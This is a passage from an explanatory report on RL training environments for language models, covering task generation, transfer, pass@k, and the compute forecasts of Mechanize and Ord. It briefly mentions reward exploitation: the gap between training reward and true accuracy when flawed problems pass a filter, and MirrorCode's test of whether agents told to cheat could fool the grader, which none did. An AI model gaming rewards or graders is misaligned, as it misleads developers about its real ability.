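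The team then had SPADE build simulated tools backed by a database. The 30-billion-parameter model rose from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use, but only from 49.0 to 52.6 on τ²-bench. This part had no fixed-environment control, so the only comparisons are with published scores from other systems. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 29.5 on τ²-bench, far below the 54.6 scored by Agent-World's model of the same size, which had first been trained to imitate a stronger model.

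### A model that sets its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, simpler loop with no documents or hints. A model writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Because Python supplies the correct results, the model can't teach itself that a wrong answer is right.

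The problem setter's reward is:

reward = 1 − solver's pass rate

The reward is zero if the solver always passes or always fails. This favours the hardest problems the solver can sometimes solve. A program that flips a coin would earn 0.5, so the system runs each program twice and rejects it if the two outputs differ.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model, starting from a single program that returns its own input, raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6. On mathematics alone, the self-taught model scored 39.1, compared with 45.8 for the best comparable model trained on mathematics problems. The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

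Training the model to set better problems added little. In a separate test with a general 7-billion-parameter model, training only the solver lowered the score by 1.4 points, while removing the earlier problems that the setter used as examples lowered it by 3 points. Most of the gain probably came from a varied supply of checked problems.

*GenEnv* (2025) also trains two models together, an agent and an environment simulator. The simulator is rewarded for generating tasks whose difficulty matches the agent's current ability. Rewarding difficulty alone has the coin-flip problem, so this kind of system needs another way to ensure that the agent learns something from the tasks.

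### Making a task harder, easier or different

Developers can also adapt tasks they already have. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, started with 100 command-line tasks and measured the model's pass rate on each. Their system then chooses whether to make a task harder, easier or merely different, and whether to change it in depth or in breadth. It assumes that making a task harder in depth lowers the pass rate by 25 percentage points and that making it easier raises it by 25. Changes in breadth have about two-thirds of that effect. The system picks the option that should bring the pass rate closest to 50 per cent, using this score:

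score = exp(−(predicted pass rate − 0.5)² ÷ 0.08)

If the model passes a task 80 per cent of the time, making the task harder in depth lowers the predicted pass rate to 55 per cent and scores 0.97, while making it different but no harder leaves the pass rate at 80 per cent and scores 0.32. If the model passes a task 10 per cent of the time, the system would choose an easier version.

A language model then rewrites the instruction, files, tests and reference solution together. The system keeps the new task only if the reference solution passes the tests. The 25-point shifts are guesses, and the selection step doesn't correct them if a rewritten task is much harder than intended.

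The comparison is fairly well controlled. Wu and colleagues made exactly 100 tasks with each of four methods, three of which used the same rewriting recipe for every task. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set and tested it on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work:

| Method | Terminal-Bench core | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 40.0 | 23.0 |
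| Few-shot (new tasks modelled on examples) | 43.2 | 24.1 |
| Self-Instruct (invents related tasks) | 45.6 | 27.3 |
| Evol-Instruct (makes tasks more complex) | 46.8 | 25.6 |
| Envs-FORGE | 49.2 | 29.4 |

Choosing a change for each task added 2.4 and 2.1 points over the best fixed recipe. Roughly a quarter to a third of the total gain therefore came from adapting the tasks. Envs-FORGE also raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 73.4 to 77.1.

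### Building an environment for each missing skill

A pass rate shows that a task is hard, but not why. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, April 2026) describes a way to look for the reason. A language model compares an agent's successful and failed trajectories and lists the skills they required. It then labels each skill in each trajectory as present, lacking or unnecessary. TRACE keeps a skill if it was lacking in at least 10 per cent of failures and its error rate was at least 20 percentage points higher in failures than in successes. The second condition removes skills that the agent often lacks even when it succeeds.

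For τ²-bench, the analysis found four such skills, including searching structured records and checking that an action is allowed before taking it. Three appeared in all ten repetitions of the analysis, and the fourth appeared in eight. A model then built a separate environment for each skill, with the same tools as the benchmark and new customer records for each task. An automatic check compares the final database with the correct one.

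Kang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench:

| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 32.9% |
| RL on the benchmark's own tasks | 37.8% |
| Agent World Model's general environments | 38.4% |
| TRACE, one skill | 40.3% |
| TRACE, four skills in one set of weights | 40.9% |
| TRACE, a separate add-on for each skill | 47.0% |

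In the best version, each skill has its own small set of extra weights, and the model chooses which set to use for a task. Much of the gain depended on this arrangement. When a single set was trained on all four skills, the lead over Agent World Model was only 2.5 points. TRACE also diagnoses weaknesses using the same benchmark it is tested on, so the result is better evidence for fixing known weaknesses than for general improvement.

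### How long the gains last

Envs-FORGE and TRACE choose what to build only once, before training, so their results can't show whether repeated rounds would keep helping. Absolute Zero and SPADE adapt throughout training. In Absolute Zero, the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off on tests similar to its training tasks, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving after 200 steps.

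Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, ran a similar loop for longer, training a 4-billion-parameter model for up to 700 steps. The model's accuracy at predicting what programs would print rose from about 14 to 71 per cent. It learned quickly for the first 160 steps, while the setter was still contributing new problems, and more slowly until about step 440, as the solver went back over old ones. It then stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the setter's proposals entered the pool, or about one per step. Most of the others were rejected because they were the wrong difficulty for the solver, although their programs ran correctly.

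Some loops improve at first and then get worse. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found this pattern in R-Zero, which trains a problem setter and a solver from the same starting model. The questions looked varied but needed nearly identical reasoning. R-Zero also encouraged variety only within each batch, so the setter could return to old patterns in later batches. *OCNR* reports a similar decline as the setter drifts towards problems the solver has already learned, and proposes a reward for problems that are new to the solver.

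SPADE's games became repetitive when Liu and colleagues removed the documents. The designer once produced the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. That version peaked around step 111 and then declined, as did a version with the documents but no memory of earlier games. The version trained on GPT-5.5's fixed set peaked around step 175. Full SPADE performed best late in the 400 steps.

Its designer showed signs of adapting. Early in the main run, 25 per cent of the physics games printed the formula needed to solve them, but this later fell to 5 per cent. The share of games that the solver won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time rose to only about a third, so the designer was still far from reliable at choosing the right difficulty by the end.

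### What the loop still needs from outside

Each method gets two things from outside the loop, a source of new material and a way to tell right from wrong:

| Method | Source of new material | Check on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 15,000 documents | Programs must run; the designer writes the scoring |
| Absolute Zero | None beyond the model itself | Python runs every program |
| Envs-FORGE | 100 existing tasks | Reference solution must pass the tests |
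| TRACE | Failures on a benchmark | Benchmark's success labels and database checks |

Pu and colleagues tested their loop without its check on tasks, which normally admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the check, the model reached 67 per cent accuracy even when its reward depended only on whether its answers agreed with one another. Without it, accuracy fell below 1 per cent, even when Python's output determined the reward. The pool had filled with programs whose output was ambiguous or changed from run to run, so the correct answers no longer taught the model anything useful.

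In the runs where the reward depended on agreement, Pu and colleagues let a fixed share of the programs that should have failed pass the filter. When that share was 5 per cent, the gap between the model's reward and its true accuracy in training nearly tripled, but its accuracy on separate test problems hardly changed. Test accuracy was still 65 per cent when the share was 20 per cent, but it was below 1 per cent when the share was 40 per cent. A laboratory that watched only its test scores could therefore miss the problem until training had failed. Letting 5 per cent through after 150 steps of training with an intact filter also did lasting damage.

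A filter can keep out bad problems, but it doesn't supply new ideas. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside, similar to SPADE's use of documents. SPADE used only 15,000 documents, a tiny fraction of what laboratories have, so raw material is unlikely to run out soon. Correctness may be harder to maintain, because SPADE's designer writes its own rules and scoring, and a game can run without errors while rewarding the wrong move.

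## Whether training in many environments transfers to new tasks

Even an endless supply of sound tasks is of limited use if a model learns only what it practises. Suppose office work consists of 10,000 distinct skills and a model needs 500 tasks to learn each one. At $2,000 per task, the tasks alone would cost $10 billion. If learning one skill also taught the model nine others, they would cost $1 billion. Without transfer, a model can improve only as fast as developers identify skills and build environments for them, and it stays weak at any skill they miss.

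### Variety matters more than volume

A good early test, by Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), used the 400 hand-built environments of *RLVE*, which SPADE later outperformed. Each environment is a program that generates endless problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or solving a sudoku, and checks the answers. The model has to solve them without running code. The researchers set aside 50 environments and trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Training on more environments consistently led to better scores on the 50 unseen ones. Even one environment can generate unlimited problems, so the extra environments must have helped by adding variety.

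Training in the 400 environments also improved performance on tasks outside the collection. Zeng and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on about 136,000 problems. About 1,100 more GPU-hours in the environments raised its average on six tests of maths, coding and logic by 3.4 points, while 3,600 more on the old problems raised it by only 0.5. The model could still improve, but it needed new problems. Still, 3.4 points is a modest gain, and both the environments and the tests consist of short, self-contained problems.

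He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compared different kinds of variety, using models with up to 14 billion parameters. They fitted their results to this curve:

loss = K × D^(−α) + floor

The loss is minus the logarithm of the success rate on held-out tests. *D* is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, *K* is a constant, and the floor is the loss that remains however large *D* gets. A larger α means faster improvement. By this formula, doubling each ingredient would cut the part of the loss above the floor as follows:

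| What doubles | α | Cut in avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate worlds, such as code repositories or apps | 0.44 | 26% |
| Variants of a world with different tools or rules | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% |

In one software test, He and colleagues kept the number of environments at 64 but replaced 64 variants of one repository with 8 variants of each of 8 repositories. The success rate in unseen repositories rose from 18.0 to 26.1 per cent.

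The same curve implies diminishing returns. Halving the avoidable loss takes nearly five times as many environments, and halving it again takes about 23 times the original number. A laboratory would make steady progress if it could keep multiplying its environments. The curve is also a weak basis for long extrapolations, since one set of 128 software environments came from only 11 repositories.

Generated environments did fairly well in these experiments. When He and colleagues replaced half of a set of real environments with ones from Agent World Model, each generated environment was worth about 0.7 of a real one. They had to replace about nine in ten before success fell 5 per cent below the level reached with real environments alone. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) reports a separate coding experiment in which training on 20,000 synthetic problems from four kinds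 of environment improved maths scores more than training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems.

The number of environments is a crude measure of variety, because a hundred online shops may all exercise the same few skills. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes a recurring finding that the reasoning tasks require matters more than their surface diversity. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) therefore selects environments from a pool of 200 by the abilities they require, and gives some evidence that a selection made for one family of models also suits another.

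### How far the gains travel

A model's gains are much smaller in environments that differ from its training. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models in one of five environments and tested them in all five. These are the gains, in points, for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Trained in | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
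|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained about 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in others, but the effect varied widely. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, a bigger gain than on SearchQA itself, because both require writing good search queries and picking out relevant details. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the model apparently came to depend on the list.

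Transfer within one environment was strong. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5 per cent. Models also forgot little when Xi and colleagues trained them in one environment after another. A model trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 86.3 on WebShop, compared with 86.5 before the TextCraft training. A laboratory taking the coverage approach can therefore add skills one at a time without losing many of the old ones.

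*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that RL in one domain often lowers performance in others. *State2State* (2026) found that RL on human-written tasks in a science game did little to improve performance on household tasks. Mid-training based on random exploration of the same game transferred better, so transfer seems to depend on the kind of practice as well as the setting. RL on search and coding alone also failed to improve general tool use in DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model.

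Transfer is easier when a new task combines familiar parts. *CrossEnv* (2026) tested models on combinations of environments that had never appeared together in training, and success rose for all three model sizes. The training tasks needed at most 14 tool calls, yet the two larger models also improved on tasks that needed 24 to 28. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, got worse on the longer tasks late in training.

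A laboratory probably doesn't need an environment for every task, but it does need some practice material similar to most of the tasks it wants a model to do. The published experiments use models much smaller than the leading ones, and larger models may transfer more of what they learn to new tasks.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

If RL only makes a model's existing abilities more reliable, its gains will end once the model can do consistently what it used to do occasionally.

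Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A high pass@1 means that a model is reliable. A high pass@256 means that it can solve a problem at least occasionally. Training can raise one and lower the other, as in this invented example with two problems:

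| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 2% | 6% | almost 100% |
| After RL | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained with RLVR to their base models (the versions before RL) in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The RLVR-trained models did better with one or a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On a maths test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

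Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest questions it had solved in one test, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that RLVR, as developers then practised it, made good answers more likely but didn't add new ways of reasoning, while distillation from a stronger model did.

One reply was that the RL runs had been too short. ProRL, a 2025 project at NVIDIA, trained a small model for much longer on a wide mix of problems. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar tasks, but levelled off on others.

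Later work on maths and science problems mostly supports Yue and colleagues. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models, including a later version of ProRL, with the models they started from. Yang split each gain into three parts, which were finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. The third never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, 3.5 per cent still counted as such after Yang resampled the models or read the solutions. However, all 20 started from models that had already learned to reason at length, so RL may have had less to add.

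Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where RL's gains come from. On a set of competition problems, RL raised a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' choices differed, which was about 4 per cent of the time. This hybrid scored 18.4 per cent. Simply making the base model start with the word "Alright" raised its score to 13.2 per cent. With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5 per cent of the problems and the RL model 61.4 per cent, so RL had improved a few important choices but made the model's answers less varied.

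RL can make new problems solvable even when overall pass@k falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable during training while a larger number stopped being solvable. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests.

A controlled experiment explains much of the disagreement. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* describes tiny models trained on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic steps. RL on problems of that length raised pass@1 but never pass@128, because the models could already solve them occasionally. RL on slightly longer problems, with 11 to 14 steps, raised pass@128 even on problems with 15 to 20 steps. Popular maths tests resemble the shorter problems, since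 pretraining covers maths heavily.

The same experiment tested transfer to a new setting, such as from problems about zoos to problems about schools. RL transferred well when simple examples of the new setting made up at least 1 per cent of the pretraining data, but failed to transfer when they made up 0.1 per cent or less. If this holds for large models, synthetic text could help RL transfer by cheaply introducing models to many fields before anyone builds environments for those fields.

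### Why long tasks may be different

On a task with many steps, an improvement in reliability can look like a new ability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that makes mistakes on 10 per cent of steps and never corrects them succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. Even its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is under 1 per cent. If the model learns to correct nine out of ten mistakes, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, although it makes as many mistakes as before.

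*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a related argument that RL produces new abilities by strengthening simple skills until the model can chain them together. As evidence of such gains in agents, *KARL* (2026) reports that an agent trained to find information did better with its best of two attempts than its base model did with its best of sixteen. Sixteen attempts is a less demanding test than the one Yue and colleagues used, since their base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained models.

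Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that RL-trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. They also compared individual decisions by putting the base and RL-trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model in the same situations. In ordinary situations, the RL version made the better choice only 47 per cent of the time on a coding task and 43 per cent on a navigation game, but these figures rose to 67 and 66 per cent after the researchers inserted a mistake. After the mistake, the RL version completed the coding task in 38.5 per cent of cases, compared with 22.9 per cent for the base model.

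Much of the improvement was therefore in recovering from mistakes. Recovering takes extra turns, and the RL models' lead shrank or disappeared when Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few. The ability to recover also helps little when a mistake can't be undone, such as sending money to the wrong account. But for long tasks that an agent can retry and correct, such as most programming, the pass@k results from maths probably understate what RL can add.

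### Patel's dilemma

Weak transfer is central to Dwarkesh Patel's argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argues that teaching models to use browsers and Excel is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not near. Patel describes AGI as AI that could automate something like 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs.

Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that other laboratories prepare their slides differently, and that every job involves a hundred small tasks like this one, which change from day to day. Patel argues that building a training process for each would cost more than it saved, and that people are valuable because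 they can pick up such tasks from a few explanations and some experience.

Patel also quotes Beren Millidge, who compares the current approach with expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. Developers now pay specialists for examples and environments rather than rules, but they still have to work through human skills one by one. Millidge thinks models that need so much of this work must lack the "critical core of learning" that AGI requires, and this made him expect AGI slightly later.

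The comparison with expert systems is fair about the labour involved, but it understates how well training can transfer. An expert system's rules were useful only in the field they described, whereas training on search questions raised the shopping score of Xi and colleagues' model by 18 points. That kind of transfer was the exception in their experiments, so the comparison is still partly right.

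Patel's dilemma is weaker if learning on the job improves gradually, as he expects. He predicted that laboratories would release an early form of it in 2026 and that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Until then, a model that learns a little on the job would still benefit from already knowing how to use a spreadsheet. Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once instead of separately for each customer. His stronger point is that most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one company, which nobody can teach in advance.

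He also thinks AI companies' spending shows what they believe, because a company that expected to automate AI research soon would not need to teach its models to make consultants' slides. But such a company might still teach them this because customers will pay for the slides this year.

Another reply is that practice in enough environments could itself teach models to learn. GPT-3 is a precedent, since it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt although its developers had trained it only to predict text. *Connect the Dots* (2026) shows that RL can train this kind of ability directly. A model did four tasks in a row in the same unfamiliar game, so it could use what it had learned from the earlier ones. Training raised its average reward from 0.18 to 0.45 on the first task and from 0.28 to 0.76 on the fourth. The advantage of having done three earlier tasks therefore grew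 from 0.10 to 0.31. The model also improved somewhat in games it had not trained on.

This is a good sign for learning on the job, but the researchers rewarded the model for learning across tasks, so the result doesn't show that the ability would emerge from practising thousands of unrelated tasks. If the ability did emerge that way, each new environment should take less practice than the one before. Xi and colleagues' results are only weakly encouraging on this point. A model that had already learned WebShop scored 82.5 on TextCraft, compared with 80.9 for one that started from scratch.

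The last reply is that models do need to practise each kind of work, but the preparation can be automated. This has become much more plausible since 2025, when Zeng and colleagues tried having leading models build environments and found it hard to keep the quality high without people. A simple generated task can now cost 8 cents. At that price, the 5 million tasks in the opening example would cost $400,000 instead of $10 billion.

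Cheap environments would also change Patel's calculation for the biologist. Setting up training for a task that takes her a few hours a week would make no sense at $50,000, but it might at $500. Someone would still have to supply her slides and say which dots are macrophages, so automation helps less with the private, local knowledge Patel has in mind.

Covering more skills with training environments could still bring rapid progress without AGI. A company could automate a lot of work by repeatedly finding valuable skills its models lack and training the models in environments built for those skills, even if the models never learned as efficiently as people. Patel's argument is therefore stronger against forecasts of imminent AGI than against forecasts of fast progress in work that environments can cover.

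### Slower progress in judgement

Some abilities may improve slowly even when training covers many environments. Ryan Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research in April 2026 that models had quite bad "taste" and "judgment" in many domains, and that these were improving substantially more slowly than the models' general ability to act as agents. He used both words for the ability to make sensible choices when the right one isn't obvious, such as which experiment to run or how to organise a large program.

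In his own trials, models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on two very large software projects whose results were easy to check. On a hard AI research task, however, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding how long to pursue each one, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

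Greenblatt attributes the strong software results to the models' ability to check their own work. They can write a set of tests and keep revising the program until it passes, so a bad decision rarely does lasting damage. He estimated that models' time horizon on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, though he had expected it to be only four times as long. On ordinary internal tasks at AI companies, he thought it was a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. If so, the time horizon on the easily checked tasks was 40 to 60 times as long as on ordinary company work.

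Automatic checking during training isn't enough to close this gap. Greenblatt compared tasks that a model can check for itself as it works, tasks that only the developer can check (for example, with a hidden answer), and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. He thought the gap between the first and second groups was much larger than the gap between the second and third. Training in more environments with good graders might therefore still leave models weak when they have no grader to consult.

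Greenblatt tentatively suggested that judgement comes mostly from pretraining or from RL in the same domain, and that it doesn't transfer well between domains. He estimated that pretraining improves perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If so, judgement in fields with few environments would improve at that slower rate, although he thought pretraining might advance unusually fast in 2026.

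The evidence from late 2026 is indirect and mixed. Zhu and colleagues' results from November fit Greenblatt's account, since RL made agents better at recovering from mistakes but not at choosing the next step in ordinary situations. Yang's results from October are more encouraging. Solving physics problems takes judgement about which principle applies and which effects to ignore, and nearly all of the RL models had trained mainly on maths. All 16 of the RL models whose starting models usually finished within the token limit became more reliable on physics, by about 3 points on average. Some judgement therefore transferred to a neighbouring subject, but physics problems have definite answers, and neither study tested the open-ended decisions that held back Greenblatt's research projects.

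## How much RL training a given gain requires

Even if training transfers well, rapid progress depends on how much training each gain requires. Two analyses from 2025 reached almost opposite conclusions about this. The founders of Mechanize expected RL to produce a leap once laboratories ran about a thousand times as much of it on far more varied tasks. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University who writes about AI scaling, calculated that RL needs such large increases in compute that laboratories would soon be unable to afford more.

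### Mechanize's forecast

Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, developers usually fine-tuned a language model for each task, whereas GPT-3 often needed only a few examples in its prompt. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predicted a similar change for RL in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. They thought models trained in a few environments were brittle outside them, and that training in thousands of varied environments would produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks.

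To estimate how much practice material this would take, they scaled up the training of DeepSeek-R1. It used roughly 600,000 maths problems, which would take a person about six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. The RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Matching what frontier developers spend on pretraining would take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times as much. If the human task time grows in proportion, the sum is:

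6 years × (6 × 10²⁶ ÷ 6 × 10²³) = 6,000 years

Barnett and colleagues thought 10,000 years was probably the right order of magnitude, similar to the human effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the game GTA V.

Six thousand years of non-stop work is about 53 million hours. A laboratory could fill that time with 600 million five-minute problems, 6.6 million eight-hour tasks or 330,000 projects of 160 hours each. The eight-hour tasks would cost about $13 billion at $2,000 each, so the forecast depends on a cheaper source of tasks.

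The calculation assumes that laboratories make 16 attempts at each task, as DeepSeek did. With 64 attempts, each task would use four times the compute, and 1,500 years of tasks would be enough. Laboratories can also reuse tasks. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites an experiment in which repeating the same problems up to 25 times worked nearly as well as using new ones. The figure of 600,000 problems may also be too high, because R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or only about 333,000 questions even if none were repeated. All these corrections reduce the number of tasks a laboratory needs to use up its compute. But more attempts at the same tasks don't add the variety that Barnett and colleagues expected to produce the leap.

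### Replication training

Barnett and colleagues expected most of the new tasks to come from what they call replication training, in which the model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new one that behaves identically. They suggest starting with simple command-line tools, such as obscure encryption programs, and moving on to websites, professional software and games.

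Replication could supply many tasks because the internet is full of software, and every working program provides the correct output to check against. Writing a large program from a specification takes a person weeks or months, so a few hundred thousand such tasks would add up to the 6,000 years. To succeed, a model has to follow long instructions precisely, notice its own earlier mistakes and keep working when a version looks good enough but isn't right.

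MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI built with METR, tests whether a model can recreate 25 existing programs. The model can run each original program and read its documentation, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. Its version must produce exactly the same output on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the model never sees. Scoring happens on a separate system without the original program, so the model can't pass by running it. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

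Developers can build a replication grader that is very hard to fool, at least for programs whose output is text. Doing this for hundreds of thousands of programs is harder. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that writing thorough tests takes a lot of engineering work. In MirrorCode, the tests came from the original developers' tests, real-world data and model-assisted generation.

Models can already do some of these tasks. According to Import AI (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced one program in 14 hours for $251, a job that METR and Epoch AI estimate would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led with 56 per cent when the benchmark launched, that every model failed the most complex programs, and that one task cost $2,600 to run. Training on such tasks would be expensive, since 64 attempts would cost about $16,000 at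 $251 each, or $166,000 at $2,600 each. A fairly small number of long tasks could use up a large RL budget.

Replication tasks are also unlike most programming, because developers rarely need an exact copy of something that exists. Barnett and colleagues doubted that this training would lead to full automation of work, and expected the resulting models to remain weak at management and open-ended planning outside software. Replication tasks also come with tests that a model can run as it works, and Greenblatt found that models were already much stronger on such tasks than on those that need judgement. More training on replication tasks may therefore help least with the tasks that models do worst.

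Some developers are trying to extend the idea to work that involves more open-ended exploration than copying a program, such as research. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) had models replicate research papers and scored their attempts with automatically generated rubrics. However, bad work is more likely to satisfy a rubric than to pass an exact comparison of outputs.

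Mechanize sells the training environments that its founders predicted AI labs would need, and their forecast ends with a job advertisement for engineers to build them. When Barnett and colleagues announced the company in April 2025, they put its potential market at roughly $18 trillion a year, the total that American workers earn. Dwarkesh Patel has invested in Mechanize, so his doubts about teaching models one skill at a time run against his financial interest.

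### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which first appeared in October 2025, began with two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. Both show accuracy on the AIME maths exam. One plots it against the compute used for RL training, and the other against inference compute, which is the compute a model uses to answer a question. Each chart covers a hundredfold increase:

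| What grows 100 times | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | about 20% | about 80% |
| RL training compute | about 33% | about 66% |

The line for RL is about half as steep as the line for inference, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. If 100 times more inference compute raises accuracy from 20 to 80 per cent, the same rise takes about 10,000 times more RL compute. Calculating from the numbers in the table gives about 4,300 times, because a 60-point rise at 16.5 points per tenfold increase takes 3.6 tenfold increases. But a later chart that includes o3 supports the figure of 10,000, with accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

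Ord also argued that RL helps mainly by letting models think for longer. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. Sonnet 3.7 scored only a little higher when both models used the same number of tokens, but it could make good use of about 30 times as many, which raised its score much more.

A more recent result closely fits Ord's estimate of 60 points per hundredfold increase in thinking. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that raising the limit on an OpenAI open model's answers from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, with no extra training, increased its average on eight maths tests from 61.2 to 78.9 per cent. At Ord's rate, four times as much thinking would add 18 points, and the actual gain was 17.7. The match is partly luck, since many answers would have ended before the old limit anyway and so used no extra thinking.

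A developer pays for training once but pays for longer thinking every time someone uses the model. Ord estimated that RL added only about 1 per cent to the training cost of the first reasoning models, while 30 times as much thinking made each use 30 times as expensive.

RL training was cheap at first because laboratories did so little of it. According to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took only 3.75 per cent as much compute as its pretraining. The effect of each further tenfold increase on the total bill depends on the starting point:

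| RL compute, compared with pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 times | 101 | 9.2 times |

In July 2025, less than three weeks after Mechanize's forecast, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought the other leading developers were not far behind. He expected 10 or 100 times more RL to bring "another jump or two" in reasoning, after which further increases would cost too much.

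He also estimated how much more RL compute it would take to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. Each generation used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Earlier research suggests that this gives about the same gain as 1,000 times more inference compute. By the same rule of doubling the number of tenfold increases, matching it would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute. Starting from Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in its data centre with five data centres of that size. The 1,000,000 figure combines several rough estimates, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or more.

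By Ord's rates, the thousandfold increase Mechanize had in mind would improve a model about as much as 32 times more thinking, or half a GPT generation on a logarithmic scale. That gain is substantial but well short of a GPT-3 moment. The two analyses can differ this much because Ord's line describes training on the tasks OpenAI was using in 2024 and early 2025, while Mechanize expected a leap from using much better tasks.

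### Replies to Ord

The evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is weak, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out. The figure comes from a few points on one company's charts of scores on one maths exam. Epoch AI also objected that OpenAI's compute axis had no numbers, but Ord's paper reproduces a version with relative numbers that confirms the hundredfold range. His comparison of o3 with GPT-5 adds little evidence, because it assumes that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL training as o3, a ratio OpenAI has not published.

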